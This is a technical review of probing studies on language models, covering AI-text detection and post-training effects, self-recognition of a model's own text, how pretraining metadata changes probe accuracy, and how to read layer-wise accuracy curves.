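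In these corpora, each pair of sources, such as students and the AI models that imitated them, has its own authorship direction, and these directions may conflict. A probe that is highly accurate on one corpus may not detect AI text elsewhere.

#### The models' own answers

Laubrock also measured how well the models answered the question themselves. The score for a text was the log probability of the answer "AI" minus that of "human". The table gives the $d'$ of this score before and after post-training, with the same prompt:

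| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B (Think) | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 |

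Most answers were close to chance or below it. The −1.01 for Qwen3 means that when a human segment was paired with an AI segment, the model preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for the human segment about 76% of the time. A general tendency to answer "human" cannot cause this, because it would shift all scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The actual one-word answers hardly varied. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

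Post-training lowered $d'$ in 14 of the 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across the six models (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fall was 0.29 when two other wordings of the prompt were included. $d'$ fell with all three wordings in only eight of the 18 comparisons, so the effect does not hold for every model and text type.

On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI authorship, although these were more typical of the students in this corpus. Laubrock suggests that the models may have picked up an outdated stereotype of stiff AI prose. Showing a model 16 correctly labelled examples helped in most cases, but the post-trained models remained worse than their base models in all five comparisons.

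Post-training also changed how the models used stated odds. If a prompt says that 80% of the texts are by an AI instead of 20%, an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by $\ln 16 = 2.77$ for every text. The base models' scores rose by 6% to 51% of this amount, while the scores of five of the six post-trained models rose by 1.3 to 3.9 times as much as they should have. Such a model could rank the texts well and still answer poorly because its threshold is in the wrong place.

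#### Where post-training acts

Laubrock traced the decline in OLMo 2 and Apertus to supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, the first stage of post-training, and used activation patching to locate it. Patching here means running one version of the model with some of its hidden states replaced by those of the other version. If the answers then resemble the other version's, the replaced states carry the difference between the two.

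At layer 16 of 32, replacing the states of the text's own tokens had practically no effect on the textbook summaries. The Apertus base model had a $d'$ of 0.43 with either its own text states or those of the fine-tuned model. Replacing its states after the text, which cover the question and the answer cue, with the fine-tuned model's lowered $d'$ to −0.42. The reverse replacement raised the fine-tuned model's $d'$ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 showed the same pattern.

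Patching at other layers showed that the positions after the text carried the difference in both models from layer 14 upwards. Below layer 14, the text states carried a substantial part of it in Apertus, up to 46% in one direction and 64% in the other, but none of it in OLMo 2. Patching also had other effects. For example, the Apertus base model scored well below the fine-tuned model when given the fine-tuned states.

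Probes showed a similar contrast between positions. A probe trained on the text tokens of a base model worked almost as well on the post-trained version, with an average loss in $d'$ of at most 0.15 at any depth. At the last position of the prompt, the average loss in the upper third of the network was 0.7 to 1.9. A researcher who took document vectors only from the text would conclude that post-training had changed very little.

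Post-training can also improve answers. When Laubrock asked the models whether negated statements about geography were true, probes could distinguish true statements from false ones almost perfectly before and after post-training. The Apertus base model tended to rank false statements above true ones, with a $d'$ of −0.88, while its fine-tuned version ranked them perfectly. The fine-tuning data for Apertus and OLMo 2 contained thousands of true-or-false questions, but Laubrock searched it and found no requests to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text.

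#### The training study

To test whether training data could cause such changes, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgments of German news articles. In one condition the added labels were correct. In others they were random, or followed a stereotype by calling the more formal articles AI-written. A further condition asked about the topic of the same articles instead. These are the resulting $d'$ values:

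| Test texts | No added judgments | Correct labels | Formality stereotype | Random labels | Topic question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New articles of the same kind | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.35 | −0.06 | −0.19 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.32 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.21 | 0.04 |

Giving the model correct labels for news greatly improved its answers on news and textbook summaries but pushed its accuracy on chat messages below chance. Probes on the chat messages still had a $d'$ of 1.32, so the signal was as readable as before. The model had learned to answer using features that distinguish AI-written from human-written news, and these features misled it on chat messages.

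Laubrock tested this on individual messages. Scores from a news probe fitted to the base model, before any of this training, correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels and at 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. Classifiers using n-grams of the same news predicted the answers less well, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.43, and added little once the probe's score was known. This is some of the best evidence that an authorship probe can detect something reflected in a model's answers, at least after the model has been trained to make that judgment.

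The study does not explain the original decline. Fine-tuning on the ordinary conversations alone, a small part of the data that OLMo 2's developers used, did not reproduce it. The models are also fairly small. Other researchers cannot repeat the authorship tests on the same texts because the three corpora are confidential or under copyright.

### Recognising a model's own text

Language models can fail to recognise their own text, even though it might be easier for them to recognise than AI text in general. In a pilot for Laubrock's study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged chat messages that they had helped to write, and called at most 7% and 14% of their own messages AI-written, respectively. Much of Claude Opus 4.6's failure was due to a strong tendency to answer "human". Its confidence ratings still ranked the human and AI messages fairly well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending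 on the prompt.

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether models can recognize their own writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one by Panickssery and colleagues in which models could to some extent distinguish their own outputs from those of humans and other models, and became very good at it after fine-tuning. In another, by Davidson and colleagues, models chose the answer they seemed to rate best, regardless of who had written it.

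Models may encode more about authorship than their answers show. According to Laubrock, a 2026 paper by Y. Zhou and colleagues found that models encode whether they wrote a text even when they fail to report it. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) found a direction in the residual stream of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that tracks self-authorship, and steering along that direction could change what the model claimed to have written. In their study, post-training enabled the model to recognise its own text. In Laubrock's, post-training usually made judgments about AI text worse, but both results can be right because the tasks differ.

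*LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) proposes a detector that uses a model's activations at a layer near the middle while the model processes a text, with or without the original prompt. One task is to decide whether the model or a human wrote the text. Success at this task does not establish self-recognition on its own, because a general detector of AI text would also succeed, so texts by other AI models are a necessary control. The other task is to identify which of several steered variants of the same model produced a text. All the candidates in this task are AI, but the detector can rely on differences that the steering introduced on purpose.

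Models tend to generate words to which they assign high probability, so their own text should be less surprising to them than other text. This difference alone could be enough for a probe to identify much of a model's own text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that an internal representation of surprise influences how post-trained models react to their own text. A probe for self-authorship should therefore have to beat a baseline that uses only the probability the model assigns to each word.

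Models seem to use a different mechanism when they have to say explicitly whether they wrote something. *From Simulation to Enaction* inserted text into a model's reply and asked whether the reply was its own. The model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that someone else had inserted the text, depending on the subject. The paper then replaced the stored attention data for the user's message with data from a run in which the model's intention matched the inserted text. The probability fell below 0.01 for four of the five subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth.

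*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models compare a reply with what they had intended to write. This comparison needs a record of the intention, which exists only within the conversation. A probe on a stand-alone document has no such record, so it has to rely on features of the text and the probability the model assigns to it.

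## How metadata in pretraining changes probe accuracy for all three properties

A web page's address often reveals who published the page and what it is about, but language models usually train on the text alone. Fan and colleagues trained a series of models on web pages with and without such metadata, then compared their hidden states using probes for topic, quality and authorship. Probes for all three properties were least accurate on the model trained without metadata. Some of the models trained with metadata also learned faster, but better probe accuracy probably doesn't explain why.

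### Earlier work on metadata

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) introduced MeCo, a method that puts the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The training loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model isn't trained to predict the name. The last 10% uses plain documents so that the model can work without metadata. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained with MeCo on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks. A model trained without metadata averaged 55.7% after the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%.

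Metadata helped even when it was meaningless. When Gao and colleagues replaced every website name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. It was 56.6% with short topic descriptions written by a language model, and 56.2% with only the ending of the address, such as "org". They conclude that metadata helps by grouping documents, and offer two hypotheses about how. The model may learn to prioritise the more useful groups, or it may form a more structured representation of the whole corpus. Probes can test part of the second hypothesis.

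Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared several kinds of metadata in models with 1.5 billion parameters and 16 layers. A model trained with full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the benchmark average that the standard model reached after 100 billion. Quality grades and labels for topic and format gave no speed-up. The benefit of addresses was larger when the prompt contained five worked examples (an average of 47.8%, compared with 46.7% for the standard model) than when it contained none (46.9%, compared with 46.7%). They did not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because of differences in data, models or evaluation software.

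Quality and topic labels may have failed because they were too coarse. The quality grade had only three values, whereas a full URL is usually unique to one page. *Beyond URLs* therefore tested finer labels, and also tried putting the metadata after the document. This matters in practice because developers of large models now use metadata too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large open model whose training documents each began with a string giving the content type, language, domain and source.

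### Labels before and after the text

Fan and colleagues used the architecture and the FineWeb-Edu data of *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, with these kinds of metadata:

| Metadata | Coarse version | Fine version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Rounded score: 3, 4 or 5 | Raw score times ten, so that two pages with grade 3 may have 27 and 34 |
| Topic and format | One of 24 WebOrganizer topics and one of 24 formats | Free descriptions by a language model, such as "healthy cooking, personal blog" |
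| Web address | – | The full address |

Special markers enclose the metadata, which is missing from a random 10% of the training data. The metadata is either prepended or appended to the document, and these positions have very different effects in a causal model.

Every token of the document can attend to a prepended label. A model that receives the label "healthy cooking" needs less evidence from the text to predict words such as "oven". The loss excludes the label, as in MeCo, so training does not directly reward inferring the label from the text.

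A document's tokens cannot attend to a label appended after them. The label can affect their hidden states only through training, because the loss includes the label and the model has to learn to predict it. A model trained with appended quality scores therefore learns the quality probe's task during pretraining, which adjusts its hidden states to make the score readable. A quality probe is almost certain to be more accurate on such a model.

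The probes never had access to the labels. Models trained with prepended metadata received an empty pair of markers before each test document.

### What the probes found

Fan and colleagues trained MLP probes on the hidden state of the 100th token at every layer of each model. The quality task used 5,000 documents for each of three grades, and the topic task used 1,000 documents for each of 20 topics. Both tasks used 90% of the documents for training and 10% for testing. The authorship task used 2,157 Guardian articles by 13 authors, with 30% held out for testing.

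The main comparison uses one intermediate layer. The standard model had the lowest accuracy on all three tasks, and these models had the highest:

| Probe | Most accurate with |
|---|---|
| Authorship | Web addresses; fine topic and format labels |
| Quality | Web addresses; fine quality scores |
| Topic | Prepended fine quality scores; appended web addresses; appended fine topic and format labels |

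Web addresses improved the authorship and quality probes whether they came before or after the text. This makes sense because a website often has regular writers and a fairly constant standard. Fan and colleagues found no consistent pattern for topic, though quality scores were, oddly, among the best metadata for a topic probe. One possible reason is that educational scores depend partly on a text's topic.

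The paper also compares fine and coarse labels across layers. With prepended labels, topic probes were more accurate than on the standard model in every case, and fine labels had a small but consistent advantage over coarse ones. With appended quality scores, fine scores gave slightly better quality probes than coarse ones but worse topic probes, especially in the early layers. The paper interprets this as over-specialisation, meaning that a model trained to predict an exact score represents other properties less well.

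The evidence for the quality half of this trade-off is weak. According to the paper's text, the fine-score model is slightly better at quality, but according to the caption of the same graph, the two models are matched. This comparison also covers only fine and coarse scores, so it doesn't show that appending fine scores makes topic harder to read than training without metadata does.

### Sampling error

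Small differences in probe accuracy can arise by chance, because another sample of test documents would give slightly different results. If a probe's true accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ independent documents, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The table applies this to the three test sets, in percentage points:

| Probe | Test documents | SE at 50% accuracy | SE at 70% accuracy | SE at 90% accuracy |
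|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1,500 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Topic | 2,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Authorship | about 647 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

If two models were tested on different documents, the standard error of the gap between them would be $\sqrt{2}$ times that of a single model's accuracy. At an accuracy of about 70%, a gap would have to exceed 3.3 points for quality, 2.8 for topic and 5.0 for authorship to be significant at the 5% level. Differences that the paper calls modest could easily be smaller than these thresholds.

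Testing both models on the same documents gives a much tighter comparison. Some documents are hard for any probe and others are easy, and these affect both scores equally. Only documents that one probe labels correctly and the other does not contribute to the gap. Suppose that quality probes on two models give these results on the 1,500 test documents:

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
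| Model A right | 990 | 90 |
| Model A wrong | 60 | 360 |

Model A has an accuracy of 72% and model B has 70%. If $b = 90$ and $c = 60$ are the numbers of documents that only A and only B got right, the gap is $(b-c)/n$, or 2 points, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{149.4}}{1500} \approx 0.8 \text{ points}$$

The gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is significant. The formula for separate test sets would give a standard error of 1.7 points, which would make the same gap look like noise. A paired test needs the predictions for each document, because the two accuracies alone do not determine $b$ and $c$.

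Fan and colleagues instead report the standard deviation over three runs with different random seeds. If all three runs used the same test documents, that standard deviation doesn't include the sampling error described above. Three runs are also very few, so with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for their mean is about ±1.2 points.

The seeds probably apply to training the probes, not to pretraining the language models. The standard model's benchmark results are identical to those in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* on all nine tests, which implies that both papers used the same standard model. Pretraining that model again with another seed might change its probe accuracy.

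The standard model came last on all three tasks, which is stronger evidence than the gap on any single task. At least five models were compared. If they were all equally good and the tasks were independent, the chance of a particular model coming last on all three would be at most 1 in 125. But the tasks aren't independent if they all use the same pretrained model, since an unlucky training run could lower all three scores.

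### Authorship and duplicate articles

The authorship probes reach 100% accuracy in the later layers, so only the earlier layers can show any difference between models. Classifying all 647 articles correctly is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%.

The number of articles suggests a more serious problem. Fan and colleagues report 2,157, but Stamatatos's corpus has 1,004 texts, fewer than half as many. The version on Hugging Face comes in several arrangements, each dividing the articles differently into training, validation and test sets. The page lists the sizes of five arrangements. Four have 444 articles each, and one has 381, apparently the same collection without its 63 book reviews. Together they contain $4 \times 444 + 381 = 2{,}157$ articles, the number that Fan and colleagues report.

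If they pooled these arrangements, the data contain only 444 different articles, most of which appear five times. With a random 70/30 split, a test article that appears five times has a $1 - 0.3^4$, or over 99%, chance of having at least one other copy in the training set. The matching totals don't prove that they pooled the arrangements, but a coincidence seems unlikely.

If the training and test sets share duplicate articles, a probe could score 100% by memorising them. Identical articles have identical hidden states at the 100th token, so test accuracy would be almost the same as training accuracy. Differences between models in the earlier layers would then reflect how easily an MLP can fit a few hundred articles, which may have little to do with style. The duplicates would also raise the standard error at 70% accuracy from 1.8 to roughly 2.7 points, because several copies of an article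 count as one independent test. Removing duplicates and testing on a new topic would solve both problems.

### Missing controls

To check that the probes work, Fan and colleagues applied the quality and topic probes to Qwen2.5, a family of more capable models. Accuracy was higher on a Qwen model of similar size than on their own models, and higher still on one with 7 billion parameters. Probe accuracy can therefore distinguish a better model from a worse one. But the check doesn't establish what the probes detect, because a stronger model may be better at encoding almost anything about a text, including its vocabulary and its source.

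The models trained with web addresses also scored higher on benchmarks than the standard model, so their better probe accuracy could come from greater general ability. A fairer comparison would use checkpoints with equal benchmark scores, such as the model trained with addresses after 60 billion tokens and the standard model after 100 billion. If probes were still more accurate on the model trained with addresses, the metadata would be the more likely cause.

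The paper reports no control task, untrained model or n-gram baseline. Their absence makes a single accuracy harder to interpret but matters less for comparing models. An n-gram classifier would score the same whichever model was being probed, so it could not explain why one model beats another, though it would still be useful to know whether the probes beat it.

Training with addresses encourages a model to encode which website a page comes from, so a quality probe might do better on the address model by identifying the website and predicting its usual grade. A more informative control would rule this out by splitting the data so that no website appears in both the probe's training and test sets.

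### Probe accuracy and faster training

If metadata speeds up training by making topic or quality easier to read, models with better probe accuracy should also do better on benchmarks. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks, in percent, compared with 46.7 for the standard model:

| Metadata | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality, coarse | 46.6 | 47.1 |
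| Quality, fine | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, coarse | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, fine | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Making topic easier for a probe to read is evidently not enough to speed up training. Prepended coarse labels show this most clearly, since both kinds improved the topic probes but neither improved the benchmark average. The model with appended web addresses was among the best for topic, yet its average was only 0.1 points above the standard model's.

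When quality scores were appended, the fine-score model averaged 0.3 points less than the coarse-score model. This is weak evidence of over-specialisation, because almost all of the gap comes from one benchmark, Social IQA, which tests reasoning about social situations. The fine-score model got 36.5% on it and the coarse-score model got 40.6%. Both models average 48.0% on the other eight benchmarks.

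The differences in the table are small, and it is hard to know how much they would vary between training runs. Gao and colleagues found that their benchmark average had a standard deviation of 0.1 points across three runs, but those runs shared the first 90% of training, so fully separate runs would probably vary more.

Some of the speed-up may not require any information in the metadata. Fan and colleagues trained another model with the same five new tokens before every text, and it averaged 47.1%. In the last layer, attention to these tokens differed between artificial documents of low, medium and high quality, but showed no such separation by topic or format. The model had apparently learned, without any labels, to use the tokens to sort texts by something related to quality.

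Different parts of a web address also have different effects. When a model received only the last part, which often summarises the page, its training loss fell almost as fast as with the full address, but its benchmark scores did not improve as much. The paper attributes the lower loss to copying, because words in the address often reappear in the text. A lower training loss therefore does not prove that a model has learned more.

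### Metadata in an artificial language

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* that metadata made probes less accurate, the opposite of the result in *Beyond URLs*. They generated texts from context-free grammars, which start with one symbol and repeatedly replace every symbol with two or three others. Each grammar had five levels of replacement, with two possible sets of rules at each level, so there were $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. The metadata named the rules used at the first level, the first three levels or all five, and preceded only half of the training texts.

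The next test used linear probes to identify the rules from hidden states averaged over five consecutive tokens, with no metadata in the input. After five tokens, probe accuracy was near chance for models trained with three or five levels of metadata, but clearly higher for the model trained without metadata. By 50 to 100 tokens, the gap had largely disappeared.

Higuchi and colleagues also had the models complete texts and measured the share of completed texts that were grammatical:

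| Levels of metadata in training | 5-token prompt | 10-token prompt | 25-token prompt | 50-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
| One | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| Three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| Five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

With 25-token prompts, training with one or three levels of metadata improved the completions by 6 to 7 percentage points, but metadata gave the probes no clear advantage at any prompt length. The better completions in this experiment therefore cannot be due to the grammar being easier to read from the hidden states.

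The paper's explanation splits the prediction of a continuation $y$ from a prompt $x$ into two parts:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_j p(y \mid x, j)\, p(j \mid x)$$

Here $j$ is the metadata, and $p(j \mid x)$ describes how well the model infers it from the prompt, which is what the probe measures. $p(y \mid x, j)$ describes how well the model continues the text given the metadata. A model that often receives $j$ gets more practice at using it to continue the text and less at inferring it. With a long prompt, $j$ is easy to infer, so the model benefits from the extra practice. This would also explain why web addresses helped in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* only when the prompt contained worked examples.

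This explanation does not fully explain why metadata barely changed the next-token loss. After five tokens, the loss was 0.8867 without metadata and 0.8866 with all five levels, and the differences at other positions were similarly tiny. A model that is worse at inferring the grammar from five tokens should also be worse at predicting the next one. Higuchi and colleagues argue that the benefit and harm of metadata offset each other, but it would be surprising if they cancelled almost exactly at every position.

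The two studies' results may differ partly because they probed different positions. Fan and colleagues took their hidden states at the 100th token, by which point the disadvantage in the artificial language had mostly disappeared. The difference in position doesn't explain why their metadata models did better than the standard model. But if it contributes to the disagreement, topic and quality probes at the 5th or 10th token should do worse on models trained with prepended labels than on the standard model. Appended labels should cause no such disadvantage, because a model trained with them always has to infer the label from the text.

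## What the shape of accuracy across layers shows

The layer with the highest probe accuracy is where a property is easiest for that kind of probe to read. Probing papers often name this layer as the place where the model encodes the property, but the peak doesn't show that the model computed the property there or that other layers lack it. The residual stream carries earlier results forward, so a topic probe that does best at layer 12 may be reading something that layer 5 added, and layer 12 may have computed nothing about topic.

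### A peak without any computation

Suppose that layer 5 adds a signal about topic to the residual stream and that no later layer changes it. The means of the two classes then stay 2 units apart. Later layers can still change how much documents of the same class vary along that direction, because they add and remove other information there. These invented numbers give a peak at layer 12:

| After layer | Distance between class means | Standard deviation within a class | $d'$ | AUC |
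|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.64 |

Only layer 5 computed anything about topic, and its signal is still intact at layer 20. The example assumes that the probe can find the signal in only one direction. A real probe can often cancel out unrelated variation by combining thousands of coordinates, so accuracy would probably decline more gently from this effect alone.

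### Gains from one layer to the next

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2022), in *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?*, measured what each layer adds to the one before it. They adapted the conditional probing of Hewitt and colleagues, using the previous layer as the baseline:

$$g_\ell = \mathrm{Acc}([h_\ell; h_{\ell-1}]) - \mathrm{Acc}(h_{\ell-1})$$

The first probe receives the vectors of both layers, joined end to end, so a layer isn't penalized for dropping old information. Each layer with a positive gain is then assigned a share of the total, which is its gain divided by the sum of all positive gains.

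They applied this to seven BERT models, each with 12 layers and trained on a different language. One pair of tasks was to label words that have their most common part of speech and words that do not. The other was to find the word on which a given word depends grammatically (its parent), and then the parent's own parent. The table gives averages over the seven models:

| Task | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain | Share of gain from layers 1–3 (%) |
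|---|---|---|---|
| Usual part of speech | 3.6 | 2.1 | 75.7 |
| Unusual part of speech | 6.1 | 1.3 | 76.5 |
| Parent | 6.1 | 2.1 | 67.1 |
| Grandparent | 6.7 | 2.0 | 61.5 |

Accuracy on unusual parts of speech peaked about halfway through the network, but the largest gain came in the first or second layer, as soon as the model could use context. Someone who looked only at the peak would place this gain several layers too late.

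Gains are also hard to interpret. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so late layers have little room to improve on early ones. Kunz and Kuhlmann also point out that residual connections let information skip layers, which would make gains less meaningful if the information alternately became easier and harder to read. In a document probe on the last token, layer 1 will almost certainly show a large gain, because the last token's initial vector contains nothing about the rest of the text. That gain would show that attention had moved some information to the last token, but not that layer 1 had analysed the document.

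The results also varied widely between models of the same size and design. Accuracy on usual parts of speech peaked at layer 2 in the Turkish model and at layer 6 in the German one. For unusual parts of speech, the peaks ranged from layer 4 to layer 11. Differences in training data or other training details may explain this, but seven models are too few to tell.

### Flat curves, plateaus and middle peaks

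A flat accuracy curve often means that a probe can predict the label from word frequencies alone. The average of the initial token vectors already contains these frequencies, and if later layers preserve them, accuracy is about the same at every layer. A curve can also be flat because the task is so easy that accuracy is near 100% at every layer. Either could explain the nearly flat curve of Van Koevering and Field's style probes. Only an intervention such as patching could show which of those layers affect the output.

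Probe accuracy may rise across layers and then level off because the model computes the property gradually and then stores it. If the probe uses the last token, the rise may instead show how many layers attention needs to bring information to that position. Probing the mean over tokens helps to separate these explanations. If the new curve is flat, the property was readable elsewhere in the text from the earliest layers. Early layers may also encode the property non-linearly, in which case an MLP probe should do well at earlier layers than a linear probe.

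The curve that peaks in the middle layers and declines in the late ones has attracted the most attention, and probes for essay grades produced it too. One explanation is that the last layers reshape the hidden state for the model's training task. Evidence from audio models supports this. *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations* (2025) found that in models trained on audio alone, linguistic information peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply in the final ones. In encoders from speech recognition systems and audio language models, it held steady or kept improving. Linguistic information is more useful in the late layers of those systems because they have to produce or understand language.

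*Layer by Layer* reports a similar contrast for images. Probes on four image transformers became more accurate all the way to the final layers, while probes on AIM, which learns to predict the next patch of an image, were most accurate in the middle layers. If specialisation for prediction causes the decline, accuracy should fall less for properties that help to predict the next word. This may be why probes for topic remain so accurate in the last layers of language models.

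Other explanations fit a late decline in accuracy equally well. The property may be encoded less linearly in later layers, as Li and Subramani found for word identity, or a few tokens with very long vectors may dominate the mean. A probe can also overfit more at one layer than at another.

The last-token vector also does not reflect all parts of a document equally. *A Residual-Aware Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) models how much each input token influences the output. With residual connections, the influence profile is typically U-shaped, with the most influence at the beginning and end. Including the effect of the text's content flattens the profile, and this flatter profile closely matches measurements on pretrained models. A last-token probe on a long article may therefore depend more on the opening and ending than on the middle. The profile builds up over the layers,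 so the vectors at layers 10 and 20 may also weight the parts of the article differently. Accuracy could then differ between the two layers even if the model represented every sentence equally well at both.

### From words to syntax to meaning

According to a popular account of layer curves, early layers handle words, middle layers syntax and late layers meaning. This account comes from *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019), which compared BERT's layers with the steps of older language software. That software labelled parts of speech first, then parsed the sentence, and later identified who did what to whom.

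They used two measures. For the first, a probe receives a weighted sum of the vectors from all layers and learns the weights $s_\ell$, which add up to 1. The centre of gravity is the average layer number under these weights:

$$E_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell$$

The second measure uses a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in score when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

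$$E_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}$$

For example, suppose a probe scores 60 with the initial vectors alone, then 80, 84, 83 and 85 as four layers are added one at a time. The improvements are 20, 4, −1 and 2, so the expected layer is $(20 + 8 - 3 + 8)/25 \approx 1.3$.

Tenney and colleagues found that parts of speech came first in the layers, followed by sentence structure, named entities, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Individual sentences did not always follow this order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes identified the semantic role of "toronto" by layer 2 or 3, but its label changed from a place to an organisation only between layers 3 and 7.

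#### Objections

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, tested these claims statistically. Across eight tasks, the expected layer had a correlation of 0.93 with the supposed order, but the centre of gravity had a correlation of only 0.32, which is not significant.

They also argue that the expected layer is misleading when improvements are spread over many layers. In a model with 24 layers, a task whose improvements come equally from layers 1 to 4 has an expected layer of 2.5. A task whose improvements come equally from all 24 layers has an expected layer of 12.5, although layer 12 contributes no more than layer 1. In the BERT study, improvements were more widely spread for the supposedly deep tasks. The largest single improvement came in the first four layers for every task, and in the first layer for six of the eight.

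Niu and colleagues also examined another 2019 paper, by Jawahar and colleagues, which ran the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues on every layer of a 12-layer BERT. The rank correlation between a task's type (surface, syntactic or semantic) and its best layer was 0.60, but it fell to 0.27 without the two surface tasks. All three syntactic tasks and four of the five semantic ones peaked between layers 6 and 9. The differences between layers could also be small, such as the 0.3 percentage points between layers 6 and 11 for the tense of the main verb.

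A probe's random seed can also affect how much the preferred layer varies between sentences. Niu and colleagues built a probe that learns which layers and token positions to draw on for each sentence. On a task about swapped neighbouring words, they recorded the layer with the highest weight for each test sentence. The standard deviation of these layer numbers was 2.2 with one seed and 0.8 with another.

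These objections don't rule out a weaker version of the order, in which simple properties such as sentence length are easiest to read from the early layers and all other properties overlap. Niu and colleagues think the data fit equally well with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers.

The most informative layers differ between models. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same order in a Dutch and a multilingual BERT, but the most informative layers came consistently earlier in the multilingual model. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared BERT with ELECTRA and XLNet, which were trained on different tasks, and found linguistic information in different layers.

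#### Current models

Li and Subramani studied models from BERT Base to Qwen2.5-7B, covering six languages, and their results only partly fit the old account. Word identity becomes harder to read from deeper layers, but inflection does not. During training, the structure for inflection stabilises early, while the representation of word identity keeps changing.

Selectivity is high for inflection (0.4 to 0.6 in most languages) and close to zero for word identity. The low value is less of a problem than it seems, because the control task is about as easy as the real one. A probe has to recognise a word to give either its dictionary form or the random label assigned to it.

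Meaning seems to be concentrated in the middle layers of current models rather than the last ones. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) averaged the vectors of sentences that share a meaning or a syntactic structure. Semantics was clearest in the central layers, while syntax remained salient over a wider range. Removing the average for a sentence's meaning had little effect on its syntactic content, but removing the average for its syntax affected semantic measurements more. The two kinds of information therefore overlap only partly, which would be unexpected if models processed them in a strict sequence of steps. *Where meaning lives* (2026) cites evidence that emotion is easiest to decode in middle layers, but also that the location of such features depends strongly on the architecture.

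Even if layers encode words first, then syntax, then meaning, that order would make few clear predictions for whole documents. A probe for topic, quality or authorship can use all three at once, and the layer where its accuracy peaks depends on which of them best predicts the labels in the training data.

### *Layer by Layer* and the middle of the network

The best-known evidence that middle layers give better representations comes from *Layer by Layer*, which tested every layer of several models on 32 MTEB tasks that involved classifying, clustering or reranking texts. The models included BERT, the causal transformers Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. The best layer was often near the middle, and it outperformed the last layer by 2% to 16% on average. A smaller experiment with three models, in *Does Representation Matter?*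 (2024), found an advantage of at least 2%.

The proposed explanation is that middle layers strike a balance between keeping useful information and discarding noise, while the last layer may be too specialised for predicting the next token. To measure how much a layer compresses a text, *Layer by Layer* places the vectors of its tokens in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$. The entropy is

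$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

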